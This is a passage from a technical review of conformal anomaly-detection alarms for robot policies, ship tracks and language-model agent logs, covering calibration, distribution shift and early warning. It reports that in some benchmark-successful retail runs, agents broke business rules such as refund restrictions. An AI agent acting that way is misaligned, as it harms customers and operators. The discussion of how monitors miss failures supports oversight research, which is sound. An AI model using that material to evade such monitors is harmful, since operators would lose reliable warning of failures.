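We can calculate whether this is surprising. For each task there are 39 successful episodes, 19 for calibration and 20 for testing. If they are exchangeable, the alarm flags at least two test episodes exactly when the two highest scores of all 39 belong to the test set, and this has probability

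$$\frac{20}{39}\times\frac{19}{38} \approx 0.26.$$

Two or more false alarms are therefore normal for a valid 5 per cent alarm. The same reasoning gives a probability of 5.9 per cent for four or more and 2.7 per cent for five or more. With a test of this size, we would need five false alarms in 20 successes, a realised rate of 25 per cent, to reject exchangeability at the usual 5 per cent level.

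The detector's results also vary between training runs. Huang and colleagues trained their network four times from different random starting points. The false-alarm rate averaged 4.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 4.1 points, and the detection rate averaged 93.4 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The false-alarm rate of 2.5 per cent in the table is therefore slightly better than average.

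False-alarm rates from the smallest experiments are very uncertain. Römer and colleagues tested the rope task on ten successes, so their false-alarm rate of 30 per cent corresponds to about three false alarms. The confidence interval for three out of ten is 7 to 65 per cent. Even with no false alarms, a test needs 59 independent successes to show with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is at most 5 per cent.

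### Injected faults and natural failures

Engineers know when an injected fault begins and can repeat it as often as they like. But they also choose its type and strength, and the faults they choose may not resemble the ones a robot will meet. Natural failures don't have this problem, but they are scarce, and people may disagree about when they began.

The surgical study allows a direct comparison, because 90 of its 320 failures were the policy's own mistakes and the researchers induced the other 230 by disturbing the scene, the sensors or the motors. The same alarm found the induced failures easier:

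| Camera | Induced failures detected | Natural failures detected |
|---|---|---|
| Wrist | 98.7% | 87.8% |
| Fixed | 56.5% | 20.0% |

The natural failure that was hardest to detect with the wrist camera was a ring that missed the post, which the alarm caught in 13 of 20 cases. In these episodes, nothing is broken and only the ring is out of place. If the robot's failures in service were mostly natural, 88 per cent would be a better forecast of the detection rate than the overall 96 per cent. Even that figure depends on the mix of failure types, because the researchers collected a fixed number of episodes for each type, while in practice some will be much more common than others.

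Good policies make natural failures harder to collect. The tissue policy succeeded in all 20 of its undisturbed runs, so every failure in that task had to be induced. One of the towel-folding policies tested by Xu and colleagues failed in only 2 of 50 runs under the original conditions. They put both failures in the test set, so the measured detection rate could only be 0, 50 or 100 per cent. At that failure rate, collecting 40 failures would take about 1,000 runs.

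Some methods need failures before they can be tested. The alarm by Feldman and colleagues, described earlier, uses them to calibrate its miss rate. Huang and colleagues note that *SAFE*, a detector built on the internal features of policies that take images and language as input, needs failed episodes for training. Both methods need separate failures for a fair test, whereas the alarms by Xu, Römer, Huang and their respective colleagues need failures only for testing.

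Xu and Römer and their colleagues also compromise by making the task harder and letting the policy fail by itself. This produces more failures without anyone scripting them. However, the successes in the harder task no longer come from the same distribution as the calibration episodes, so the false-alarm rate there can't confirm or contradict the theorem. Huang and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring false alarms only on undisturbed successes and using the disturbed episodes only to measure detection. Their false-alarm rate therefore tests the guarantee, but it doesn't measure how often the alarm would flag a robot that copes with a disturbance and finishes the task.

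## Experiments that measure error rates after the policy or task changes

Several experiments from 2026 measure how far the realised error rate departs from the nominal rate when the calibration and deployment data no longer follow the same distribution. In some, the anomaly score affects the robot's actions. In others, the robot gets tasks that were not in the calibration set, or the policy changes.

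### A score that controls the robot

In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) studied simulated robot arms whose policies take camera images and a written instruction. At each replanning step, the policy receives the same instruction in four phrasings and plans eight actions for each. The anomaly score is the average distance between the four plans, so it is high when the wording changes the plan.

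The controller built by Li and colleagues uses this score to decide how many of a plan's eight actions to carry out before replanning. It carries out all eight if the score is low, four if it is moderate, and one if it reaches an upper threshold. They set the upper threshold by the conformal rule, so that the score should reach it at no more than 10 per cent of replanning steps in successful runs. In ordinary runs, where the robot always carried out all eight actions, the score exceeded the threshold at 15.6 per cent of steps. When the controller used the score to choose the number of actions, the rate rose to 33.3 per cent.

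Replanning more often in confusing places can raise the share of high scores even when the building is no more confusing than before. Suppose our delivery robot takes 800 small actions, 80 of them in confusing places where the score is above the threshold. If it replans after every eight actions, it does so 10 times in confusing places and 90 times elsewhere, so 10 per cent of the scores are above the threshold. If it replans after every action in confusing places, it does so 80 times there and still 90 times elsewhere, so the share rises to 80/170, or 47 per cent. Li and colleagues found that the share rose within every individual task, so a different mix of tasks cannot explain the increase.

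The first-alarm argument from the section on whole episodes doesn't apply here because it requires the robot to behave normally until the first alarm, and this controller already shortens its plans when the score is moderate.

Li and colleagues therefore claim the 10 per cent rate only for a monitor that checks the score on a fixed schedule and never influences the robot's actions. Even this claim needs some caution, because the rate was 15.6 per cent in the ordinary runs, which come closest to that setup. They don't explain the excess. They calibrated on some tasks and tested on others from the same set of ten, so the test tasks may have been slightly harder to plan for. With so few tasks, the excess could also be due to chance.

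They suggest two fixes but did not test either. An engineer could calibrate on runs in which the score controls the robot and repeat this until the threshold stabilizes, much as the iterative planner does for its safety margin. Or the engineer could weight the calibration scores by how often the controller visits each kind of state.

### A threshold from other tasks

In the same study, Li and colleagues applied a 10 per cent threshold from one set of tasks to another. In one set, the robot had to put various groceries in a basket. In the other, it had to find the right bowl from a description of the bowl's location. The median score was 0.012 in the grocery tasks and 0.023 in the bowl tasks. With the transferred threshold, 39 per cent of replanning steps exceeded it, and the controller called for help in half of all episodes.

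### Certifying false alarms and early detections together

Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, tried to make an alarm more robust by certifying both its false-alarm rate and its early-detection rate. Their monitor, VLA-TuG, is a small network that reads a robot policy's internal activations and outputs a failure score. An *early detection* is an alarm at or before the time the failure becomes apparent. They sought a threshold $h$ with a false-alarm rate of at most $\alpha$ and an early-detection rate of at least $\beta$.

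They use Learn then Test, a method that Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in 2021. It treats each candidate threshold as a hypothesis: "this threshold breaks at least one of the two targets". Suppose the threshold causes $a$ false alarms among $n_s$ successful calibration episodes and misses the early detection of $m$ among $n_f$ failed ones. The p-value of the hypothesis is

$$p(h) = \max\big\{P(\mathrm{Bin}(n_s,\alpha) \le a),\; P(\mathrm{Bin}(n_f,1-\beta)\le m)\big\},$$

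where $\mathrm{Bin}(n,q)$ is the number of successes in $n$ independent trials that each succeed with probability $q$. A small p-value means that a threshold breaking either target would be unlikely to do this well by luck.

Testing many thresholds makes it more likely that an unsuitable one passes by chance, so the method has to be strict. Podolinsky and colleagues start at 40 points on a grid of 181 thresholds and move along the grid from each point for as long as the p-values stay below 0.1/40, or 0.0025. With at least 90 per cent confidence, every threshold that passes meets both targets.

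With 80 successes, 100 failures, a false-alarm target of 20 per cent and an early-detection target of 35 per cent, for example, a threshold passes only if it flags at most 6 of the successes and catches about 50 of the failures early. With a false-alarm target of 10 per cent, it could flag only one of the 80 successes.

A *run* in this study is one split of the tasks into familiar and new ones, with its own trained monitor and calibration set. A run is *certified* if at least one threshold passes. Otherwise the method returns no threshold, which means the monitor or the calibration set isn't good enough for these targets.

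At false-alarm targets from 15 to 50 per cent, between 4 and 7 of the 14 runs obtained no certificate, and at 10 per cent no run obtained one. These counts are partly a result of how Podolinsky and colleagues paired the targets, matching each false-alarm target with the highest early-detection target that at least half of the runs could certify. Every certified run met both targets on new episodes of familiar tasks.

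### Why the certificates held more often on new tasks

On new tasks, the false-alarm target held in 40 to 86 per cent of certified runs, depending on the target. In Podolinsky and colleagues' comparison, the maximum-score threshold from the section on whole episodes met the same targets in 0 to 21 per cent of runs, and a time-varying band met them in 0 to 29 per cent. The early-detection target held in 57 to 90 per cent of certified runs. The other two methods have no early-detection target.

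No theorem covers these results. The binomial calculation assumes that the calibration episodes are independent draws from the distribution on which the alarm will be used, and a new task has a different distribution. The total variation bound would still apply, but nobody knows the distance between the distributions of the familiar and new tasks.

The average false-alarm rates show where the advantage comes from:

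| False-alarm target | Certified runs | Certified threshold, familiar tasks | Certified threshold, new tasks | Maximum-score threshold, familiar tasks | Maximum-score threshold, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 7 of 14 | 5.3% | 9.8% | 14.2% | 25.8% |
| 20% | 7 of 14 | 10.4% | 15.5% | 19.2% | 37.2% |
| 25% | 8 of 14 | 12.4% | 22.7% | 25.1% | 48.7% |
| 30% | 7 of 14 | 15.2% | 24.5% | 28.6% | 56.9% |
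| 40% | 10 of 14 | 24.1% | 43.3% | 37.6% | 69.8% |
| 50% | 10 of 14 | 31.1% | 59.2% | 46.1% | 79.2% |

On new tasks, the false-alarm rate rose by a factor of 1.5 to 1.9 with certified thresholds and 1.7 to 2.0 with maximum-score thresholds. The certified thresholds mostly stayed within their targets because their false-alarm rates were far below target before the task changed. A certified threshold with a 50 per cent target behaves almost exactly like a maximum-score threshold with a 30 per cent target, so an engineer could get much of the same protection by using a maximum-score threshold with a lower target.

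Because the certified thresholds were more conservative, they detected fewer failures early. At the 20 per cent target, they caught 58 per cent of failures early on familiar tasks and 37 per cent on new ones, compared with 73 and 62 per cent for the maximum-score threshold.

The comparison also favours certification in two ways. The percentages for certification leave out the runs that obtained no certificate, while those for the other methods include all 14. Podolinsky and colleagues also fault the maximum-score threshold for meeting its target in only 57 to 71 per cent of runs, even on familiar tasks. But the threshold's guarantee concerns the average over calibration sets, and the averages in the table are close to the targets or below them. The evidence on new tasks is also limited, because six of the 14 runs share two sets of new tasks, leaving only ten different sets in all.

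Podolinsky and colleagues also use the two targets to calculate a lower bound on the share of alarms that are real, which ranges from 58 to 71 per cent. The bound is high mainly because the policy failed in 58 per cent of their episodes. For a robot that rarely fails, the same targets would give a much lower bound.

### A language model tested on other subjects

In *C-GRPO*, Fayyazi, Azizi and colleagues (2026) measured how new tasks affect a language model that they had trained by reinforcement learning on school maths problems. During training, the model attempts each problem several times. The method builds a set of plausible answers from these attempts, adding answers from most to least frequent until their combined share reaches a conformal threshold. Sampling for a problem can stop once the set contains a single answer.

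They calibrated the threshold on 200 school maths problems at a nominal coverage of 88 per cent and then used it on harder subjects:

| Test questions | Estimated distance from calibration questions | Coverage according to the bound | Realised coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 0 | 87.5% | 87.9% |
| Algebra | 0.06 | 81.5% | 83.6% |
| Competition maths | 0.15 | 72.5% | 76.8% |
| Graduate-level science | 0.29 | 58.5% | 70.4% |

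The error rate rises from 12 per cent on school maths to 30 per cent on graduate-level science. The lower bound on coverage is the nominal coverage minus the total variation distance and a small correction for sample size. It allows for the worst case, in which the whole difference between the subjects moves correct answers out of the prediction set. The actual loss of coverage was between 61 and 75 per cent of the estimated distance, and the gap between the bound and the actual coverage grew from 0.4 to 11.9 percentage points.

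The distances are uncertain because Fayyazi and colleagues estimated them from a few features of the questions, such as how often the model solves them and how much their vocabulary overlaps. Two sets of questions can match on these features and still differ in other ways, so the true distances may be larger, which would make the true bound even looser than it appears from the table.

When Fayyazi and colleagues instead trained and calibrated a separate model for each subject, realised coverage was within one percentage point of its target. But the target was lower, because their method reduces it when the model rarely finds the correct answer. For graduate-level science, the target was 44 per cent and realised coverage was 43.9 per cent. The old threshold from school maths missed its target by 18 percentage points but covered far more correct answers.

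### The same predictor with different actions

A change of policy can raise the error rate even if neither the score nor the environment changes. Mittal and Gupta (2026) examined this in *Calibrated for Which Policy?* using 192 recorded movements of a real robot arm. A fixed dynamics model predicts the next camera image from two earlier images and the arm's movement, and the score is the prediction error. Larger movements tend to have larger errors, with a correlation of 0.80.

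To simulate a new policy, Mittal and Gupta drew the calibration cases mainly from small movements and the test cases mainly from large ones. Nominal coverage was 90 per cent. They also tried the likelihood-ratio weights described in the section on changed policies, which they estimated by training a classifier to distinguish calibration from test movements by size.

| Total variation distance | Minimum coverage without weights | Realised coverage without weights | Realised coverage with estimated weights | Effective number of calibration cases, out of 500 |
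|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 65% | 81.6% | 90.6% | 366 |
| 0.46 | 44% | 69.0% | 91.8% | 175 |
| 0.64 | 26% | 55.0% | 90.9% | 73 |

Weighting removed the loss completely but made the threshold less precise. Capping the weights at 5 to regain some precision lost too much coverage to be worthwhile. For the largest shift, the cap raised the effective number of cases from 73 to 125 but reduced coverage to 83.8 per cent.

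This experiment is close to a best case for weighting. The calibration and test samples came from the same 192 movements, so any movement in the test could also have appeared in the calibration data. The two samples differed only in the size of the movements, which was the feature the classifier used. With a new policy on a real robot, the engineer would have to identify which features of the states and actions had changed. The experiment also covers only single steps, so it avoids the long products of ratios that make weighting difficult for whole episodes.

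### New weights and an old threshold

Retraining can also change the score itself if the score comes from the retrained network. VLA-TuG, for example, takes the policy's internal activations as input, so new policy weights would change that input even for an identical camera image.

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *Continual Calibration*, fine-tuned five language models on sequences of tasks and repeatedly measured the coverage of the original thresholds, which had a nominal level of 90 per cent. Across seven sequences of classification and multiple-choice tasks, coverage fell by an average of 20.6 points and accuracy by 5.4 points. In the most striking case, coverage dropped from 92 to 61 per cent while accuracy stayed within three points of its starting value.

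Coverage can fall while accuracy stays the same, because accuracy depends only on the model's top answer. Suppose the prediction set contains every label with a probability of at least 0.3. Before fine-tuning, the model gives a wrong label 0.6 and the correct one 0.35, so its top answer is wrong but the set contains the correct label. After fine-tuning, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.08, so the top answer is still wrong and the set no longer contains the correct label.

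Accuracy sometimes stays stable because it was low to begin with. In one example, training a small model to classify the sentiment of film reviews cut its coverage on a different task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, from 87 to 34 per cent. Accuracy on that task changed by only two points, but it had little room to fall because it started at 30 per cent, which is no better than guessing among the three possible labels.

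Shihab and colleagues kept 200 labelled examples of each task out of training, scored them again with the updated model and set a new threshold for each task. This reduced the average loss of coverage from 20.6 to about 1.5 percentage points. The remaining loss may be due to chance, since the coverage of a 90 per cent threshold set with 200 examples varies with a standard deviation of about 2 points. On one long sequence of tasks, coverage fell by 33.1 points with the old threshold, 12.8 points with a threshold calibrated only on the latest task, and 5.6 points with a single new threshold for all tasks. Ten training methods designed to preserve accuracy on earlier tasks left losses of 22 to 30 points.

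Rescoring works so well here because the questions stay the same whichever model answers them. A robot's deliveries, however, depend on its policy. An engineer who rescores old deliveries with the new network gets correct scores, but for deliveries the old policy produced. The engineer still needs to weight the old deliveries or collect new ones to correct for the change in behaviour.

### Choosing a policy with the calibration data

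A guarantee can fail when engineers use the calibration data to choose a policy (see the section on changed policies). *Training Under Challenge* (2026) measures this effect for policies that search for failures in neural networks. The certified limit on the policy's miss rate held in 95.3 per cent of repetitions when the researchers fixed the policy before calibration, but in only 40.5 per cent when they picked the best of 20 policies on the calibration data.

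This is close to the probability that 20 independent certificates would all hold at once, which is $0.953^{20}$, or about 38 per cent. Dividing the permitted error among the 20 policies raised the observed figure to 98.1 per cent. Engineers who compare several retrained versions of a robot should divide the error this way, or calibrate the version they select on fresh data.

### Small and large losses by cause

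The table puts the main results on a common scale, with coverage converted to error rates:

| What changed | Nominal error rate | Realised error rate | After a correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score controls the robot (Li and colleagues) | 10% | 33.3% | not tested |
| Threshold from another set of tasks (Li and colleagues) | 10% | 39% | 15.6%, with a threshold from the same set |
| New robot tasks, maximum-score threshold (Podolinsky and colleagues) | 20% | 37.2% | 15.5%, with a certified threshold where one existed |
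| New subjects (Fayyazi and colleagues) | 12% | 16 to 30% | not tested for the same model |
| Different actions (Mittal and Gupta) | 10% | 18 to 45% | 8 to 9%, with weights |
| New network weights (Shihab and colleagues) | 10% | about 31% on average | about 12%, with rescored examples |

The table lists four causes of higher error rates: a score that controls the robot, new tasks, different actions and new network weights. Each raised the realised error rate to at least three times the nominal rate in at least one experiment. The smallest loss, about four points, came from moving between two similar kinds of maths problem. The sizes of the losses are weak evidence of which cause is worse, because the researchers chose how different to make the tasks and movements.

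The causes differ more clearly in the corrections they require. If only the model's weights change, rescoring a few hundred stored examples is enough. If the policy chooses familiar actions in different proportions, reweighting the stored examples can work without any new outcomes. New tasks require calibration cases from those tasks. If the score controls the robot, it must also control the robot during the calibration runs. Retraining the delivery robot would change both its score and its routes, so rescoring the old deliveries would correct only part of the error.

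## Evidence from recorded ship movements and software agents

In the experiments described so far, researchers mostly ran the policies themselves and chose the tasks, faults and changes. Other studies apply conformal alarms to recordings of behaviour that the researchers did not influence. The oldest of these studies use ship tracks, and the newest use logs of *language-model agents*, programs in which a language model decides which command to run or which link to click next.

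### Ships and their crews

*Conformal prediction for distribution-independent anomaly detection in streaming vessel data* (Laxhammar and Falkman, 2010) introduced conformal anomaly detection and applied it to ships. An unexpected stop or a departure from the usual route can indicate smuggling, hijacking or an imminent grounding, but only a handful of analysts watch the 3,000 to 4,000 commercial vessels typically in the Baltic Sea, according to *Anomaly detection in trajectory data for surveillance applications*.

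The tracks usually come from the Automatic Identification System. A moving ship uses it to broadcast its identity, position, speed and heading every few seconds (Smith, 2016, *The efficiency of conformal predictors for anomaly detection*). International rules require the system on passenger ships, tankers and larger vessels generally.

A ship's human crew chooses course and speed from what it observes, so it formally follows a policy. But researchers can't freeze that policy, rerun it from the same start or look up its action probabilities, so they can't use the likelihood-ratio weights from the section on changed policies. The recordings also mix thousands of crews, who respond to weather, traffic and company orders. The guarantee therefore depends on whether each new track resembles a random draw from past traffic. A storm that diverts fifty ships on the same day would break this condition.

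### A score that can only rise

Laxhammar and Falkman (2011), in *Sequential Conformal Anomaly Detection in trajectories based on Hausdorff distance*, compare a new track with its nearest neighbours among the old ones. For each point of the new track $A$, find the closest point of an old track $B$. The largest of these gaps is the *directed Hausdorff distance* from $A$ to $B$:

$$d(A,B) = \max_{a \in A}\,\min_{b \in B}\,\lVert a-b\rVert.$$

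The anomaly score is the sum of the distances to the $k$ most similar old tracks.

Suppose $k=1$ and a ferry stays within 100 metres of an old track for an hour. Its score is at most 100 metres, although it has completed only half the crossing. If it then strays 3 kilometres from every old track, the score jumps to at least 3 kilometres and stays there even if the ferry returns to its route. Measuring from the old track to the new one instead would make every ferry look anomalous until it arrived, because the old track includes the destination.

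Early alarms are possible because new points can raise the new track's score but never lower it. Laxhammar and Falkman use the full conformal version, which also scores each old track against all the others, including the new one. As the new track grows, the old tracks can only get closer to it, so their scores can only fall. The new track's p-value therefore never rises (if the random number that breaks ties stays the same), so once it drops below the alarm level, it stays there. As with the maximum-score method for robot episodes, checking at every moment adds no false alarms.

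The distance ignores the direction of travel because it treats a track as an unordered set of points. So a ship that sails the wrong way down a busy lane is close to many old tracks and gets a low score.

Uneven traffic density is another problem. If tracks run 20 metres apart in a harbour channel and 2 kilometres apart in open water, a ship 200 metres outside the channel gets a lower anomaly score than an ordinary ship at sea. In *Online Detection of Anomalous Sub-trajectories* (2012), Laxhammar and Falkman therefore divide each track into overlapping windows and compare the density of tracks around each window with the density around its neighbours. By this measure, the ship outside the channel scores about 10 and the ship at sea about 1. The whole track takes its highest window score, so its score too can only rise as the track grows. The time-varying band for robots similarly adjusts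 for elapsed time rather than place.

### Alarm rates without labels

The 2011 study used two public data sets and reported high sensitivity to labelled anomalies with a low false-alarm rate. Laxhammar and Falkman (2014), in *Online Learning and Sequential Anomaly Detection in Trajectories*, tested a nearest-neighbour detector on four labelled data sets. The detector classified tracks about as well as an established method and needed very little tuning.

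The most direct test of calibration is in Laxhammar and Falkman (2015), *Inductive conformal anomaly detection for sequential detection of anomalous sub-trajectories*. They ran a split version of the method on recorded vessel tracks, and the share flagged was close to the chosen level. This is encouraging because real traffic is not guaranteed to be exchangeable.

But nobody had labelled those tracks, so the result concerns the rate of all alarms, true and false. If anomalies are equally common in the old and new tracks, the two groups are still exchangeable, and the alarm flags the chosen share of tracks however many anomalies they contain. At a level of 1 per cent, 4,000 tracks produce about 40 alarms whether 30 of them belong to smugglers or none do. A calibrated alarm rate on unlabelled data is therefore evidence that traffic was stable, but it doesn't show how many anomalies the alarm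 caught.

Labels are scarce because having a person check every track would defeat the purpose of the alarm, as Laxhammar and Falkman point out in the 2012 paper. Leaving out every flagged track doesn't work either, because some of these tracks are normal and the threshold would drop a little each time. Laxhammar and Falkman suggest a compromise similar to Label-Trim, in which a person checks only the flagged tracks and removes the confirmed anomalies.

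Smith proposed two performance measures that use average p-values and require no labelled anomalies. He also suggested replacing the single class of normal tracks with a hierarchy of classes, for instance by type of vessel. This resembles the separate thresholds for each floor in the robot example.

### Logs of language-model agents

Benchmarks for software agents automatically label each run by whether it completed its task. In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) collected 62,227 labelled runs, mostly from public archives. The runs come from WebArena (tasks in a web browser), τ²-Bench (customer service with software tools), SkillsBench (a wide range of tasks) and TerminalBench (work on a command line). They cover 17 agent programs and 39 language models, far more policies than any of the robot studies.

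PrefixGuard turns each step into a short record of the action and its result. A small recurrent network, which keeps a running summary of the steps so far, then estimates the risk of failure. Some versions predict failure within a few steps, and others at any later point. Unlike most of the robot alarms, the network learns from both failed and successful runs.

The threshold comes from the maximum-score method, applied to successful runs held out from training, with a nominal false-alarm rate of 10 per cent. The table shows the actual false-alarm rates on new successful runs, averaged over three trainings of the network. The last column gives the standard deviation expected from chance alone if all the successful runs were independent.

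| Benchmark | Successful runs for calibration | Successful runs for testing | False alarms, predicting failure within 3 steps | False alarms, predicting any later failure | Expected standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 136 | 135 | 7.4% | 9.1% | 3.6 points |
| τ²-Bench | 718 | 718 | 12.3% | 10.8% | 1.6 points |
| SkillsBench | 301 | 301 | 9.0% | 10.1% | 2.4 points |
| TerminalBench | 1,111 | 1,122 | 9.5% | 10.9% | 1.3 points |

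All these rates are within one and a half standard deviations of 10 per cent. On τ²-Bench, all 18 trained networks exceeded the nominal 10 per cent rate, and the highest average for any prediction window was 13.1 per cent, about two standard deviations too high. This is less serious than it looks because the networks share the same calibration and test runs, so one unlucky split affects them all. Huang, Hu and colleagues note that the 10 per cent limit holds only in expectation, which is the marginal guarantee described in the section on exchangeable data.

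Huang, Hu and colleagues also split the data in a way that favours these results. They divided each task's runs at random, so the calibration and test runs come from the same mix of tasks and agents and are close to exchangeable by design. TerminalBench has 34,397 runs but only 89 tasks, or nearly 400 runs per task. For an agent that meets new tasks, the 1,111 calibration runs would therefore provide far less evidence than 1,111 independent runs. The paper states that performance on unseen tasks and agents has not been measured, and the robot experiments in the previous section suggest that false alarms could increase considerably.

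### How early the warnings came

An alarm counted as a detection only if it sounded before the last step of a failed run. The next table also shows how much of the run remained when the alarm sounded, averaged over the detected failures.

| Benchmark | Detected, predicting failure within 3 steps | Run remaining | Detected, predicting any later failure | Run remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 51% | 7% | 66% | 61% |
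| τ²-Bench | 99.7% | 17% | 88% | 63% |
| SkillsBench | 74% | 8% | 70% | 80% |
| TerminalBench | 96% | 23% | 88% | 71% |

Detection rates can be misleading when reported without warning times. A simpler anomaly score, based on how often each type of action had occurred, caught every failure on three of the four benchmarks with the same 10 per cent budget, but on average its alarms came with only 4 to 8 per cent of the run left.

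On SkillsBench, the average warning came only a fifth of the way through a run (last column), or after about six steps of a typical run. The network may have detected a mistake by then, or it may have recognised a task that agents usually fail, since every task in the test set also appears in training. Both kinds of warning count as correct here, but the second would not carry over to new tasks.

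*Doomed from the Start* (2026) reports that the internal activations of an agent's language model predict failure before the agent's visible behaviour becomes comparably informative. Monitors that use these activations need access to the model's internals, which a log of actions doesn't contain.

Failures are also much more common in these benchmarks than they would be in a useful product. On WebArena, agents fail 78 per cent of the time, so about 96 per cent of the alarms for any later failure are correct. If the error rates stayed the same for an agent that fails on 5 per cent of its tasks, only about 28 per cent of the alarms would be correct.

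### Successful runs that broke the rules

Even an automatic check can give a doubtful label. Huang, Hu and colleagues checked 359 retail runs from τ²-Bench against five rules, including one that allows refunds only to the original payment method or the customer's gift card. In 21 of the 265 runs that the benchmark counted as successes, the agent had broken at least one rule.

Like the anomalies in the robot's calibration set, such runs can make the alarm less sensitive. If 8 per cent of the calibration runs broke the rules and had the highest scores, the alarm would flag only about 2 per cent of the properly successful runs, while its overall false-alarm rate would still look correct. The actual effect is probably smaller, since a monitor trained on the benchmark's labels is unlikely to give these runs high scores.

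### Replaying a log

A log is enough to measure how often the first alarm is false, how often the monitor misses a failure and how early the alarm comes. This follows from the first-alarm argument in the section on whole episodes.

If an operator had ended each TerminalBench run at the first alarm for any later failure, the failed runs would have been 62 per cent shorter on average, but 11 per cent of the successful runs would have been cut off before they finished. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much a step costs and how much a finished task is worth.

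The log can't show the effect of any other response, such as whether an agent would have recovered after a hint or whether a suspicious ship would have changed course after a radio call. Huang, Hu and colleagues call for controlled studies to test whether correcting rule violations improves the outcome. Smugglers who know about the alarm might also change their routes, and recordings made before it was introduced wouldn't reflect that change.

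Simulators avoid part of this problem because researchers can restart a run from the middle. In *From Actions to Understanding*, Kaur, Padhi and colleagues (2026) ran a language-model agent many times from the same step in two simulated environments. They used the average outcome to judge whether that step had helped, and a conformal test to label it as successful or failing. A log contains only one continuation of each step, so researchers usually can't tell from it which step caused a failure.

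The results for ship tracks and PrefixGuard come from stored recordings, not from an audit of an alarm in regular operation. Such an audit would have to examine cases without an alarm as well as those with one, which takes a lot of work when failures are rare. If one in 1,000 cases without an alarm is a missed failure, a person who checks 1,000 of them at random still has a 37 per cent chance of finding no failures.
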